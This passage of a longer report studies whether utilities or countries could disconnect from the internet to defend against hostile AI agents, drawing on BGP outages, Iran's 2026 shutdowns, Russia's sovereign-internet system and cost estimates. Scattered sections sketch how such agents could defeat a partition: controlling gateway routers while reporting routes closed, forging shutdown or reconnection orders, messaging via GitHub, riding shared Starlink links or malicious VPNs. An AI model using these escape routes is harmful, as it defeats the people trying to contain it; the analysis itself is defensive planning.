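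This was a serious problem for a company trying to stay online, because some of its visitors' traffic went to a dead end. A utility trying to isolate itself would want that result, and once it had shut the port, a false route would deliver no traffic to it.

Backup links help in an outage but complicate a partition. The meeting service GoToMeeting suffered little in the 2020 outage because it switched to a second carrier, while the restaurant booking service OpenTable lost traffic throughout. During a partition, a company like GoToMeeting would have to cut the backup link as well, and prevent its own equipment from activating it automatically when the main link went down.

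Other large carriers eventually disconnected from CenturyLink. NTT began disconnecting about three hours into the outage, and Telia followed an hour later at CenturyLink's request. The disconnections probably helped the routers recover by reducing the flood of messages. CenturyLink warned customers that they might have to reset their BGP sessions by hand to reconnect, according to a notice reproduced by the SANS Internet Storm Center.

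### Facebook locks itself out, 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected itself by accident. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traced the failure to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the private network joining its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess available capacity instead took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook's audit tool was supposed to block dangerous commands, but a fault in it let this one through.

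The company's DNS servers then made the failure worse. They were still running, but they had lost contact with the data centres, and Facebook had programmed them to withdraw their own routes in that situation. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* said it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centres at once.

A mistake that took effect almost immediately took about six hours to repair, according to BTW Media, an internet industry news site. The engineers would normally have fixed the backbone remotely, but their usual access depended on the networks that were down, and their backup access failed too. Many of their diagnostic tools needed the DNS. They had to travel to the data centres and work on the equipment there. Meanwhile, employees had lost email and internal messaging, and some could not enter their offices because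 their digital badges had stopped working, as Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports. (Canada's Rogers network locked out its own engineers in much the same way in 2022.)

A utility could easily do the same thing to itself. Its staff might use a laptop at head office to isolate the control network, then find that they can no longer reach that network from the laptop. Some equipment may also shut itself down when it loses contact with a distant server, as Facebook's DNS servers in effect did. That is sensible when the loss of contact means that the equipment is broken, but during a deliberate partition it would switch off healthy equipment. Operators are unlikely to find every such setting by reading documents, so they'd have to disconnect the network in an exercise and see what stops. Facebook's drills for major outages helped it to restart.

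Facebook had some of the best network engineers in the world and faced no adversary, yet it needed most of a working day to undo one command. A smaller organisation would probably need longer to reverse a mistaken partition while agents were interfering.

### The attempts to disconnect Russia, 2022

In Egypt and at Facebook, the people who disconnected the networks also controlled them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine tried to get outsiders to disconnect Russia.

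On 28 February, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers located in Russia. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN's agreed policies didn't allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative and that it had to stay neutral. The European address registry, one of the five that Vermeer identifies as possible points of control, also refused to take away Russian networks' addresses.

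Two big American carriers left Russia, both citing security as a reason. Cogent began ending service to its Russian customers on 4 March, and Lumen, formerly CenturyLink, announced a few days later that it was disconnecting its network there. Russia stayed online because its main carriers also bought connections from other foreign companies and exchanged traffic at sites abroad. Traffic moved to other paths, as it had when CenturyLink's network failed in 2020.

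These refusals and half-measures count against any plan that depends on quickly winning the cooperation of the organisations that run the internet. They may count for less in a crisis with AI agents. ICANN declined to take sides in a war between two states, but acting against hostile software wouldn't require it to do that. The carriers that stayed in Russia had customers to lose, whereas agents on their routers would threaten the carriers themselves. But carriers would have to judge disputed evidence about a new kind of threat, while in 2022 everyone could see the invasion on television. ICANN's reply also took two days, which was fast for ICANN but slow compared with agents that can copy themselves in under an hour.

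### Few gateways or thousands of networks

How fast a country can isolate itself from the internet depends mainly on how many organisations have to obey the order. Egypt had 52 internet providers, but only a handful mattered. Most of its routes disappeared within 20 minutes, which is consistent with five telephone calls made three minutes apart. States that send their international traffic through a few gateways can also isolate themselves quickly, and Iran and Russia have built systems to do so.

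The United States is at the other extreme. According to the October 2026 count on RIPE's mailing list, the registry region that consists mostly of the United States and Canada has 19,533 autonomous systems that announce addresses and 1,930 that carry traffic for others. The African registry's region, which covers nearly the whole continent, has 2,096 that announce addresses. At Egypt's pace, one official would need four days of continuous calling to telephone 1,930 carriers.

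A government could contact many carriers at once, or send a single order to all of them. Many carriers have no foreign links and would not need to act. But nobody has a complete list of those that do, and it would have to include companies such as Google and Amazon, which run their own cables. Each operator would also want to check that the order was genuine before cutting off its customers. That would take longer than usual if agents could forge official emails and imitate officials' voices. Agents could also forge an order to reconnect.

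A country that connects to the internet through a few state gateways can be isolated quickly, but those gateways would also be valuable targets. If agents controlled the gateway routers, they could leave some routes open while reporting that all were closed. In a country with thousands of independent networks, agents would need to control many routers to do this across the whole boundary.

### Cutting off a single utility

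Cutting off one utility is far easier than isolating either kind of country, because all of the utility's outside links end at a building or device it owns. Most autonomous systems are at the edge of the internet, and Huston found that a large number have five or fewer neighbours. Many smaller utilities aren't autonomous systems and buy a connection from a carrier. A water company with two carriers and a backup radio link can disconnect all three without asking anyone's permission or disrupting any other network.

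BGP's automatic rerouting, which makes it so hard to cut off a country, can't reconnect the company once it has disconnected its last link, because no other path exists. Hidden links are still a danger, but they would be on the company's own sites, where its staff can look for them. A payment network or an ambulance service has a harder task, since it must keep using carriers' fibre between its own sites.

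However, a utility that only changed its routing might remain more connected than it realised. Huston found that 52% of the address blocks in the IPv4 table were parts of larger blocks also in the table. If the water company's addresses are part of its carrier's larger block and the company withdraws its own route, outside routers will use the route to the larger block instead. They will send the traffic to the carrier, which can pass it on to the company if the port is still open.

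During Egypt's shutdown, engineers noticed that the fibre between Egyptian providers was still lit after the BGP sessions had ended. They could in theory have set up routes over it by hand, as could AI agents that controlled the routers at both ends. The telephone network also kept working, and some people used it to dial in to their providers.

Withdrawing routes also makes impersonation easier. If the water company stops announcing its addresses, agents who control a router elsewhere could announce them instead and receive traffic that customers or suppliers meant for the company. About 45% of IPv4 blocks have no signed record of who may announce them, so other networks could not automatically detect a false announcement of those addresses. The company can avoid most of this risk by unplugging its cables and asking its carrier to keep announcing the addresses and discard any traffic sent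 to them.

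## Countries that have cut themselves off: Iran, Russia and others

Iran has come closer than any other large country to a long national partition. Its government kept most of its people off the global internet for more than 100 days between January and May 2026, and for most of that time it tried to keep domestic services working. Egypt's shutdown in 2011 lasted five and a half days, too short to show whether a country can keep running on its own networks.

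The case is a seriously flawed test of a partition against AI agents. Iran's government mainly wanted to control what people could say and read, so it could tolerate leaks that agents would exploit. It had been preparing for almost 20 years. It also wasn't fighting an intruder that had already spread through the country's machines, so nobody learned whether isolation would have helped against one.

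### How Iran closes its border

Iran sends most of its international traffic through one state-owned company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes only one other main gateway, a research institute that mostly serves universities. It also cites reports that the government controls all the major telecoms operators in one way or another. The government can therefore cut off most international traffic by giving an order to one company.

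The National Information Network (NIN) is Iran's domestic network, designed to keep local services running when the government cuts foreign links. According to Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026), the project involves building data centres and promoting Iranian apps, and busy domestic services have to move their data onto it. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* describes an effort to provide a domestic replacement for every foreign service officials blocked, such as the video site Aparat for YouTube. People normally use the NIN and the global internet side by side, but when foreign links are cut they have only the NIN.

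TIC closes the border by filtering traffic. During the January blackout, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space stayed in the routing table, but traffic fell almost to zero because TIC was discarding it at the border. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), from Filterwatch, a project of the US-based human rights organisation Miaan Group, suggests that withdrawing all the routes would have removed the infrastructure the government needed to make exceptions to the blackout.

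The best-known exception is the "white SIM", a mobile line that the border filter lets through. Those eligible include officials, approved journalists, professors and traders. Some larger institutions also have exempt connections on their premises. In 2026 mobile operators began selling a restricted version of the white SIM, often called Internet Pro, to businesses that showed a licence and proof of identity.

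These checks let the government trace whoever misuses a line, but they would do little to stop software. A phone with a white SIM can reach the global internet and the NIN at the same time. An agent that got onto the phone from abroad could use it to attack domestic machines, and the owner might never notice.

### January: the domestic network goes too

The first blackout began on 8 January, in the second week of mass protests, after the Supreme National Security Council gave TIC the order. TIC first withdrew its IPv6 routes. Filterwatch thinks it did this because TIC's inspection equipment handles IPv4 better. The main cut came almost five hours later. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* records that traffic fell by nearly 90% in the half hour after 16:30 UTC and reached practically zero around 18:45. Egypt's providers had withdrawn most of their routes in 20 minutes,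 so having a single gateway company doesn't guarantee a fast cut.

In earlier blackouts the NIN had mostly stayed up. This time, Filterwatch reports, the authorities shut it down too, as well as white SIMs, mobile phones and even landlines. The Internet Society (2026) noted that many local websites, including those of the main news agencies, had become unreachable. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) reports that banking and local apps, which had worked through previous blackouts, no longer did.

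It is hard to tell how complete the domestic shutdown was. Filterwatch supports its account with a measurement in which only about 3% of devices in Iran still responded to probes from abroad. A closed border would have stopped those probes even if the devices could all reach one another. Filterwatch also describes volunteers who ran a messaging app for hundreds of thousands of people on domestic infrastructure that stayed up during the blackout. Most ordinary users probably lost the NIN for about nine days, while parts of it kept running.

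Domestic services came back first. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic messaging apps and the ride-hailing app Snapp on the 17th, followed by Google Search. Aceto and colleagues date the end of the total shutdown to 18 January, when the first signs of foreign traffic appeared. Most networks became reachable from abroad only on 26 or 27 January, almost 20 days after the cut.

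The January shutdown is poor evidence on whether the NIN can run alone, because the government turned the network off deliberately. Protesters could use it to organise, and the government cared more about stopping them than about keeping banking running. National partitions generally carry this risk, because the officials who can isolate essential networks can usually switch them off too, and may have reasons to.

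After January, Iran moved to a whitelist. The approved foreign services included Google, Gmail, the main app stores, ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where anyone can publish code. The list made sense for keeping businesses running but would have been bad at keeping out AI agents, which could have left each other messages on GitHub, as other agents later did on a public wiki.

### Eighty-eight days on the domestic network

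On 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the government cut the country off again within hours. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that traffic at the three main operators dropped sharply around 10:30 local time and fell to almost nothing around 15:30. Aceto and colleagues cite estimates that foreign connectivity was about 4% of normal at first and 1% a day later.

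The switch to the NIN went much more smoothly than in January, with little disruption to domestic services. News agencies published a list of the sites people could still use, including maps, translators, messaging apps, social security and the civil registry. Officials had also prepared for a failure of the NIN, telling people to go to their local mosque or tune in to a particular FM frequency for news if television and telephones stopped working.

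Pro-government accounts claimed that banking, video streaming and ride-hailing were working. Factnameh, which otherwise harshly criticizes these accounts, agrees that domestic services kept working. But the published list covers websites and apps, so it gives little idea of whether hospitals, waterworks or power control rooms lost anything they needed.

The domestic network began to falter after two weeks, on 13 March, according to Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026). The messaging app Bale became inaccessible to many users on the 14th, and its rival Rubika was offline by the 15th. A third, Eitaa, announced that it would delete users' files larger than 50 megabytes because it was running out of storage. Snapp and two state news agencies had repeated outages. One Tehran resident tried to report a suspicious vehicle and was told that police couldn't check the number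 plate because their systems were down, though Filterwatch cautions that such accounts are anecdotal.

Several causes are possible, and nobody outside Iran can say how much each contributed. Eitaa's notice suggests overload, as would be expected if millions of people moved onto domestic apps at once. Bombing may have damaged cables and power supplies. Operators may also have disconnected equipment themselves. TIC told system administrators to back up their data immediately, one mobile operator reportedly cut its links to some TIC sites, and there were unverified reports that whole data centres had shut down.

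Some Iranian experts thought these steps were meant to protect the NIN from cyberattacks, while others feared they were preparations for a total blackout. If the first group was right, operators were dividing up the domestic network to stop an attack from spreading through it. A government facing entrenched agents would probably have to do the same, because agents inside a national network could move between millions of machines.

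The government also took white SIMs away from many holders in March, including Oil Ministry staff who used them for oil transactions. Presumably the staff had needed the cards to deal with buyers and shippers abroad, whom they couldn't reach over a domestic network even if it had its own messaging apps.

The March failures were serious but seem to have been temporary, since Factnameh still described domestic services as operational in early April, 39 days into the cut. This is moderately encouraging evidence that a country could run on its own network for a few months. But Iran had spent two decades building data centres and domestic apps, and its messaging services still ran short of capacity within about two weeks. A country that relied on foreign cloud companies and tried to improvise a NIN in a crisis would almost certainly do much worse.

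### The bank failures

Iran's banks had trouble during and after the cut. From 9 March, the online systems of Bank Melli and Bank Sepah were down for more than a week. Domestic media blamed "hardware changes". The news site Tabnak, citing another outlet, reported that Bank Melli had turned off its own servers to avoid an attack like one that had reportedly hit Bank Sepah. Many cash machines in Tehran broke down or ran out of notes, so people couldn't easily use cash instead.

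On 13 June, 18 days after the government began reconnecting the country, services failed at Bank Melli, Bank Tejarat, Bank Saderat and the Export Development Bank. The official explanation was an attack on communications infrastructure that all four shared, according to Dawn's *Iran says limited cyberattack disrupts services at four banks, state media says* (2026). A day later, an official said that card services at Tejarat and Saderat were fully restored, according to Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026).

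This was too optimistic. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's four major banks face sixth day of service hacks* (2026) reported that mobile banking, internet banking and card-to-card transfers were still widely down at all four banks on 19 June. By then, officials were blaming a technical fault. Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) reported that some customers were still having problems more than three weeks after the failure. The head of the state company that runs banking systems said they depend on old IBM mainframes, which can take weeks to restart.

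Supporters of tighter restrictions said that reconnecting to the global internet had exposed the banks to attack, and that Iran should expand the NIN and isolate its infrastructure further. The communications ministry rejected this. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, carried the opposite argument, that domestic infrastructure increases vulnerability to such attacks. It also quoted a post saying that interbank services had stopped for several hours during a new attack to keep the damage from spreading.

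The timing slightly supports the isolationists, since the June failure came soon after reconnection. But Bank Melli had also failed in March, when foreign connectivity was at about 1% of normal, so reconnection can't fully explain its failures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Cyberattack Hits State Banks in Iran* reports that a later attack spared the private banks. If reconnection alone were enough to bring a bank down, private banks should have suffered too. This suggests the cause was something the state banks had in common, such as the shared infrastructure that officials mentioned in June.

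This evidence can't settle the argument, because the government has published no technical report on how the attackers got in or what they exploited. If they came in over a foreign link, isolating the banks would have helped. If they were already inside, or had an insider's help, isolation would have made little difference to the attack, and connecting several banks to one domestic system would have made the damage worse.

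Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, made a different case against isolation in September. He said that widespread use of tools for getting round the blocks weakens the state's control over security, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars (Vesti.az, *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*). These tools are mostly VPNs, which carry a user's traffic to a server abroad through an encrypted tunnel. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) cites a business association's estimate that 82% of Iranian users rely on them. Filterwatch found that the security of many of the proxies people shared in January was unclear. A malicious VPN app would be a good way for AI agents to get onto millions of phones.

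Isolation can also make a country's internal network less secure by limiting its access to hardware. *From .com to .gov* (2025), an essay by someone who lived through the June 2025 blackout, mentions that sanctions had left Iran short of hardware and dependent on insecure grey-market equipment. Both problems are worse for a whole country than for a utility, which can forbid its staff to install VPNs and doesn't have to cut off the public.

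That 2025 blackout is the Iranian case closest in purpose to a defensive partition. The government cut foreign access during a 12-day war with Israel, while attackers were hitting banking, radar and communications systems. It said it wanted to deter further cyberattacks. The essay calls the result an improvised shield against foreign intrusion, but it is unclear how well it worked.

The same goes for 2026. Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said in May that about 500 communications sites were attacked during the war without much disruption to daily life. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) takes this to mean cyberattacks, and asks what the blackout was for if it didn't prevent them. But Iran was being bombed, so Hashemi may have meant physical attacks on buildings and masts.

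### Satellite terminals and sold access

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX, bypasses TIC. Owning a terminal is illegal in Iran, but activists and smugglers had brought in thousands. In January the government used what Prakash describes as military-grade mobile jammers against the service, and searched Tehran for dishes on roofs. Over two days in early March, Filterwatch saw no direct jamming of Starlink signals. Residents quoted in *Iran* (Ameri, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, said the black-market price of a terminal had risen from around $1,000 to more than $5,000.

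Many owners shared their connections by setting up a small VPN server at home, which friends and relatives elsewhere in the country reached over the NIN. Filterwatch estimates that this could multiply a terminal's reach by up to 20. Even one terminal shared this way can break a partition, because each server joined the domestic network to the global internet at a point that TIC didn't control. An AI agent could use such a link as easily as a person could.

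Other leaks seem to have run through the official system. Payande interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users, and found that dealers began selling special connection profiles in the second week of the war, at 40 or more times the pre-war price of bypassing the filters. The profiles didn't work like ordinary VPNs, and Payande thinks they may have depended on a limited number of controlled gateways. If so, somebody with authorised access was probably reselling it. Ten interviews can't show how common this was, but any long partition that leaves a few people connected will tempt them to sell their access.

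Approved users remained visible abroad throughout the shutdown. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found networks of whitelisted accounts still publishing steadily on X. The government intended this because it wanted supporters to keep presenting its version of the war.

Cutting connectivity to 1% of normal can be enough for a censor, because it takes nearly everyone offline, but it would fail as a barrier against AI agents, which need very little capacity to coordinate.

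### Reconnection, and where Iran stands now

The government reconnected the country because of public anger and business losses. President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on 12 May, which voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access. Reconnection began the next day, 88 days after the cut. Within hours, an administrative court ordered the committee to suspend its work after complaints from four opponents, but the government carried on. In a survey published at the time, only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

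The public quarrel was about who had the authority to decide. Filterwatch's detailed account of it doesn't mention anyone inspecting domestic systems to see whether they were safe to reconnect. If AI agents were entrenched outside, whether those systems were safe would be the main question, and after three months without foreign trade or contact with relatives abroad, the pressure to reconnect would be just as strong.

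Traffic recovered more slowly than the number of connected devices. Cloudflare (2026) measured a peak of 40% of the year's maximum on 26 May. The monitoring company Kentik put traffic at about 60% of its pre-January level two days later, and traffic was still below normal in late June. Domestic data centres hadn't recovered their foreign access either, and the authorities were allowing stable access only if they knew who rented each server.

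Iran is now back online with its filters and privileged tiers in place. In September, Vesti.az reported that foreign access had returned to its level before the latest restrictions. At the end of October, parliament was considering tighter controls, according to *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026). On 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) described rising prices and continuing restrictions. Both articles appeared on opposition sites, which have an interest in emphasizing the problems, although Galestan was relaying an investigation by a Tehran newspaper.

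### Russia: a switch for thousands of operators

Russia has tried to gain a similar ability to disconnect, though its network developed differently. Its sovereign internet law, which took effect in November 2019, requires operators to install filtering equipment that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. If the authorities declare a threat, the regulator can take over traffic routing. The law also provides for a national DNS, so Russian domain names would still work if the country lost contact with the servers abroad.

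Russian authorities have tested disconnection in individual regions. In December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign sites and apps for about a day, and many VPNs stopped working too. A test this short can reveal that a Russian service depends on a foreign server, but not that a service would fail after a month, when a certificate expires or spare parts run out. Regional tests also provide little evidence of what would happen if the whole country were cut off at once.

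A complete cut would be harder in Russia than in Iran because Russia has thousands of independent operators. Many developed as private businesses that made their own arrangements for exchanging traffic, and some have their own links abroad. The state therefore has to install its equipment in every network that matters, keep it working, and make sure no traffic goes around it. An operator the regulator has missed, or one that has quietly bypassed a faulty device, could leave a route open.

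The regulator's control centre is also as attractive a target for agents as a state gateway. An intruder who took it over could reopen the border or use the same equipment to shut down domestic traffic that the country was relying on.

Russia has used whitelists far more than its plans for total isolation. Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate and send back video, so in 2025 Russian authorities began shutting down mobile internet in one region after another. So that daily life could continue, they drew up a whitelist of services that would stay available on phones during a shutdown, including the government services portal, domestic social networks, Yandex and the big online shops. In March 2026 there was a shutdown in Moscow. By July, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, which includes Moscow and the surrounding regions, were unrestricted.

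This shows that a state can impose whitelisting on tens of millions of phones for months, in a region at the centre of its economy. But home and office lines mostly kept working, so banks, hospitals and companies could still reach the wider internet. Like Iran's, the whitelist includes sites where anyone can post.

### China, North Korea, Afghanistan and Tonga

China constantly filters traffic at its border, blocking selected foreign sites and services while letting most other traffic pass. It is better prepared for a long separation than Iran, which lacks China's robust domestic search engines, cloud systems and social platforms, the economist Hassan Mansur told DW. China has not tried to disconnect the whole country. But after riots in July 2009, the authorities cut Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, off from the internet for about ten months, leaving residents with a limited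 set of local sites. The rest of China could keep supplying Xinjiang throughout, but neighbours might not do the same for a country that had cut itself off.

North Korea never connected most of its people to the internet. They use a domestic network called Kwangmyong, with its own sites and email, while a small number of officials, researchers and foreigners have internet access. This is close to a permanent air gap for ordinary users, but it is a poor model for a country whose hospitals and banks already depend on online services. Outsiders also know almost nothing about how reliably the network runs.

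Afghanistan had no separate domestic network to fall back on when, on 29 September 2025, the Taliban government shut down the country's fibre network for about two days. Mobile phone service also failed, because the masts relied on the same fibre. Banks couldn't process transactions, airlines cancelled flights, and United Nations agencies resorted to radio and a few satellite links. The government could quickly cut the country off from the global internet, but doing so also cut the connections that domestic services needed.

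Tonga was cut off involuntarily on 15 January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only international submarine cable and the cable linking the main island to others in the group. Local calls on the main island returned within days, and satellites carried a small amount of international traffic, but the international cable took about five weeks to repair. A government that unplugs its cables at the landing station can reconnect them in hours, but if they are cut at sea, the country has to wait for a repair ship, which will usually come from abroad.

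## Estimates of what disconnection costs

The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost about $90 million (quoted in West, 2016, *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*). That is $18 million a day, or roughly 20 cents per Egyptian. Published estimates for Iran's wartime shutdown in 2026 range from $2.2 million to $80 million a day. A government deciding whether to act on a doubtful warning would want a narrower range, because it has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the damage from waiting.

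### Three ways to price a shutdown

West, who worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, starts from the size of the digital economy. For a national shutdown, the formula is:

Direct loss = yearly GDP × fraction of the year offline × digital economy's share of GDP

West then adds 1.54 times the direct loss for effects on the rest of the economy, for a total of 2.54 times. The formula multiplies the loss by the share of the population affected for a regional cut, and by the share with mobile subscriptions for a mobile cut. West takes the digital economy's share of GDP from Boston Consulting Group, which put it at 3.4% in France, 5.4% in the United States and 12.4% in the United Kingdom.

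The formula leaves out lost tax, lower productivity among workers elsewhere, and damage to investors' confidence, so West calls the results conservative. They could also be too high, because the formula assumes that digital firms produce nothing during the cut and never catch up afterwards. The 1.54 comes from an estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere. That is a poor guide to losses over a week, because a café that depends on a software company's staff, for example, doesn't close on the day the internet goes down.

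The monitoring group NetBlocks uses a version of this formula in its online calculator, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, along with another method designed for sub-Saharan Africa. NetBlocks says the tool gives only "rough estimates". The tool's last listed update, in November 2021, raised the digital shares of the big economies by 10% for each year since Brookings published them. Five years of such increases would raise the British share from 12.4% to about 20%.

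Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, bases its estimate of the cost of a shutdown mainly on research in 14 countries between 2005 and 2010. That research found that doubling mobile data use raised growth in GDP per head by half a percentage point on average. Deloitte assumes that a shutdown reverses this gain, and scales the loss up to include fixed lines. By this method, a day offline costs $23.6 million per 10 million people where more than 79% of the population is online, $6.6 million where 49% to 79% is, and $0.6 million where less than 49% is.

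Deloitte warns that these figures may be too high for very short disconnections and much too low for long ones. They are also old. In 2010, few shops took payments through a phone, and many offices still had a paper system to go back to. A firm that has since discarded its paper system would lose more from a disconnection than it originally gained from the internet.

The third method uses statistics from real shutdowns. Governments tend to shut down the internet during unrest, which itself hurts the economy, so the effect of the shutdown is hard to isolate. The Internet Society (2025) tries to separate the two effects in its NetLoss calculator. A first model predicts the length of shutdowns from conflicts, elections and whether the country had a shutdown in the previous year. A second relates the predicted length to GDP, unemployment or foreign investment, allowing for inflation, education,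 urbanisation and the age of the population. The approach works only if elections and past shutdowns affect the economy solely by making new shutdowns more likely, which is doubtful because investors may hold back over the election itself or because the last shutdown alarmed them.

The calculator multiplies the second model's coefficient by 100, by daily GDP, by the number of days, and by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's illustration, a total shutdown of India for 10 days in 2021 costs $83 million, or 0.03% of what the country produced in that time. The last factor is odd because it makes a total blackout look less harmful in a year when governments also blocked many individual apps.

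### A month offline in a rich country

Suppose a country of 50 million people goes offline for 30 days. If its GDP per head is $43,500, the average for Deloitte's best-connected group, it produces about $5.96 billion a day, or $178.8 billion over the 30 days.

Deloitte's method gives a loss of 5 × $23.6 million × 30, or $3.5 billion. The Brookings method with the American digital share gives a direct loss of 5.4% of $178.8 billion, or $9.7 billion. Adding 1.54 times that amount brings the total to $24.5 billion. The table also shows the Brookings result with the French and British shares, and what NetLoss would give with the coefficient and type share from the Indian illustration.

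| Method | Loss over 30 days | Share of 30 days' GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss, Indian illustration | $0.05 billion | 0.03% |
| Deloitte, high connectivity | $3.5 billion | 2.0% |
| Brookings, French share (3.4%) | $15.4 billion | 8.6% |
| Brookings, US share (5.4%) | $24.5 billion | 13.7% |
| Brookings, British share (12.4%) | $56.3 billion | 31.5% |

With the American share, the Brookings result is about seven times Deloitte's. The addition for knock-on effects accounts for a factor of 2.54. The remaining factor of 2.7 arises because Brookings assumes that one sector stops completely, while Deloitte assumes that the whole economy becomes about 2% less productive.

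The digital share matters just as much, and there is no agreed way to measure it. West also cites McKinsey, another consultancy, which put the British share at 5.4% in 2011. Growth explains some of the gap between that and 12.4%, but the share is unlikely to have more than doubled in five years. With McKinsey's figure, the last row of the table would fall to $24.5 billion.

The NetLoss figure is far too low to be believable for a rich country. Its coefficient is only illustrative, and the model is based on shutdowns that happened mostly in poorer countries. Many of those shutdowns were short or partial and would barely show in a year's GDP.

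None of the methods accounts for which services depend on the internet. A supermarket isn't part of the digital economy, but it loses most of its sales if its tills can't reach the bank. If a blackout stopped card payments and deliveries for a month, the loss could easily exceed the highest figure in the table. Deloitte's figure would probably be more accurate if those services kept running on domestic networks.

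### Why the estimates for Iran differ

Most estimates of the direct loss in Iran are between $30 million and $40 million a day. In *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, Factnameh (2026) multiplies a daily GDP of $1,016 million by a digital share of 4% and gets $40.6 million. In January, Iran's communications minister put the loss at 5 trillion tomans a day, which is $38 million at the central bank's exchange rate and $32 million at the free-market rate. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million, or $70 million to $80 million with indirect losses included.

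ThePrint's *Iran's 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) reports that NetBlocks estimated a total cost of more than $2.6 billion after about 70 days, or about $37 million a day. The estimates support each other less than their agreement suggests, because NetBlocks and Factnameh both start from the digital share of GDP, and the minister didn't explain the official calculation. Kolahi's higher figure seems to rest on a rule of thumb that indirect losses are about as large as direct ones.

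Estimates based on business data vary more. The Iran Blockchain Association used field data and interviews with executives to estimate losses of $16.6 million to $44.3 million a day, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026). The same study gives a total of up to $3.88 billion over roughly 70 days, although 70 days at the top daily rate would be only $3.1 billion. Abbas Ashtiani, an industry guild official, put the daily loss at $10 million to $15 million in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* and at $30 million to $35 million elsewhere.

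The communications ministry gave the lowest figure. Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War* reports that the ministry counted $91 million in lost revenue at digital and telecoms businesses during the war, or $2.2 million a day. Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts '$335m direct damage' on IT sector* describes the same sum as lost profits rather than revenue. Either way, the ministry was trying to count what businesses had lost, while Factnameh counted everything the digital economy would normally produce. Ride-hailing, messaging and online banking mostly kept working on the NIN, Iran's domestic network, so $40 million a day is probably too high for the digital sector alone, though it may still be too low for the whole economy.

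War and sanctions make it hard to isolate the shutdown's effects. According to Gulf News, strikes damaged petrochemical and steel plants that supplied other factories, and port restrictions delayed imports. Officials said a million jobs had gone, but nobody can say how many would have survived with the internet on. ThePrint quotes the owner of a Tehran clothing business who blamed the job cuts mainly on "the digital siege, not the bombs". The business had lost 80% to 90% of its marketing channels, most importantly Instagram. But its website had also gone down for several days because an airstrike damaged the data centre.

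The war can also make estimates of the shutdown's cost too high, because formulas based on normal GDP count sales that people under bombardment wouldn't have made anyway. Kolahi said the country was losing the equivalent of four bridges a day and doing more damage to itself than the war had done to its infrastructure. The second claim is very unlikely given the war losses reported in *Iranian experts estimate economic losses from Operation Epic Fury at $280 billion* (Knox, 2026). Even at $80 million a day, 88 days offline would cost $7 billion, or 2.5% of the $280 billion.

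### Moscow's mobile cuts

The usual figure for Moscow in March 2026 is up to 1 billion roubles a day. It comes from IT industry sources, as Volokita (2026) explains in *US$12.6 million gone every day*. They told the newspaper Kommersant that five days of restrictions had cost 3 billion to 5 billion roubles, so 1 billion a day is the top of their range. They too used the digital economy's share of output, this time for the region.

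Moscow's daily loss of $12.6 million was about a third of NetBlocks' figure for Iran. But Moscow has only about 13 million people, so its loss per person was about a dollar a day, compared with 40 cents in Iran, even though Moscow's home and office lines mostly kept working. An hour of lost work or a missed taxi ride costs more in Moscow because the city is much richer.

Mobile internet carries 50% to 70% of Russia's data traffic, according to *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW, so cutting it alone can disrupt a great deal. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) reports that couriers, taxis and shops suffered most, and that many retailers couldn't process payments. Some of the disruption is hard to put a monetary value on. *Moscow's Mobile Internet Is Back. But for How Long?* (Garvey, 2026) describes public toilets going out of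 order and people going back to paper maps.

### What a partition would save

A partition should cost less than a blackout because people can still pay, travel and order goods over the networks inside the partition. Iran offers a rough comparison. In January, when the NIN went down too, the communications ministry estimated that businesses lost 20 trillion tomans over 238 hours, or about 2 trillion a day. During the war, when the NIN was running, its estimate was 0.4 trillion a day, a fifth as much.

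The ministry has an interest in praising the domestic network, although it also opposed the shutdown. Part of the improvement came from preparation, since many large businesses had moved their databases to Iranian data centres after January. The ministry may also have counted losses differently the second time. An improvement is easy to believe, but the factor of five is much less certain.

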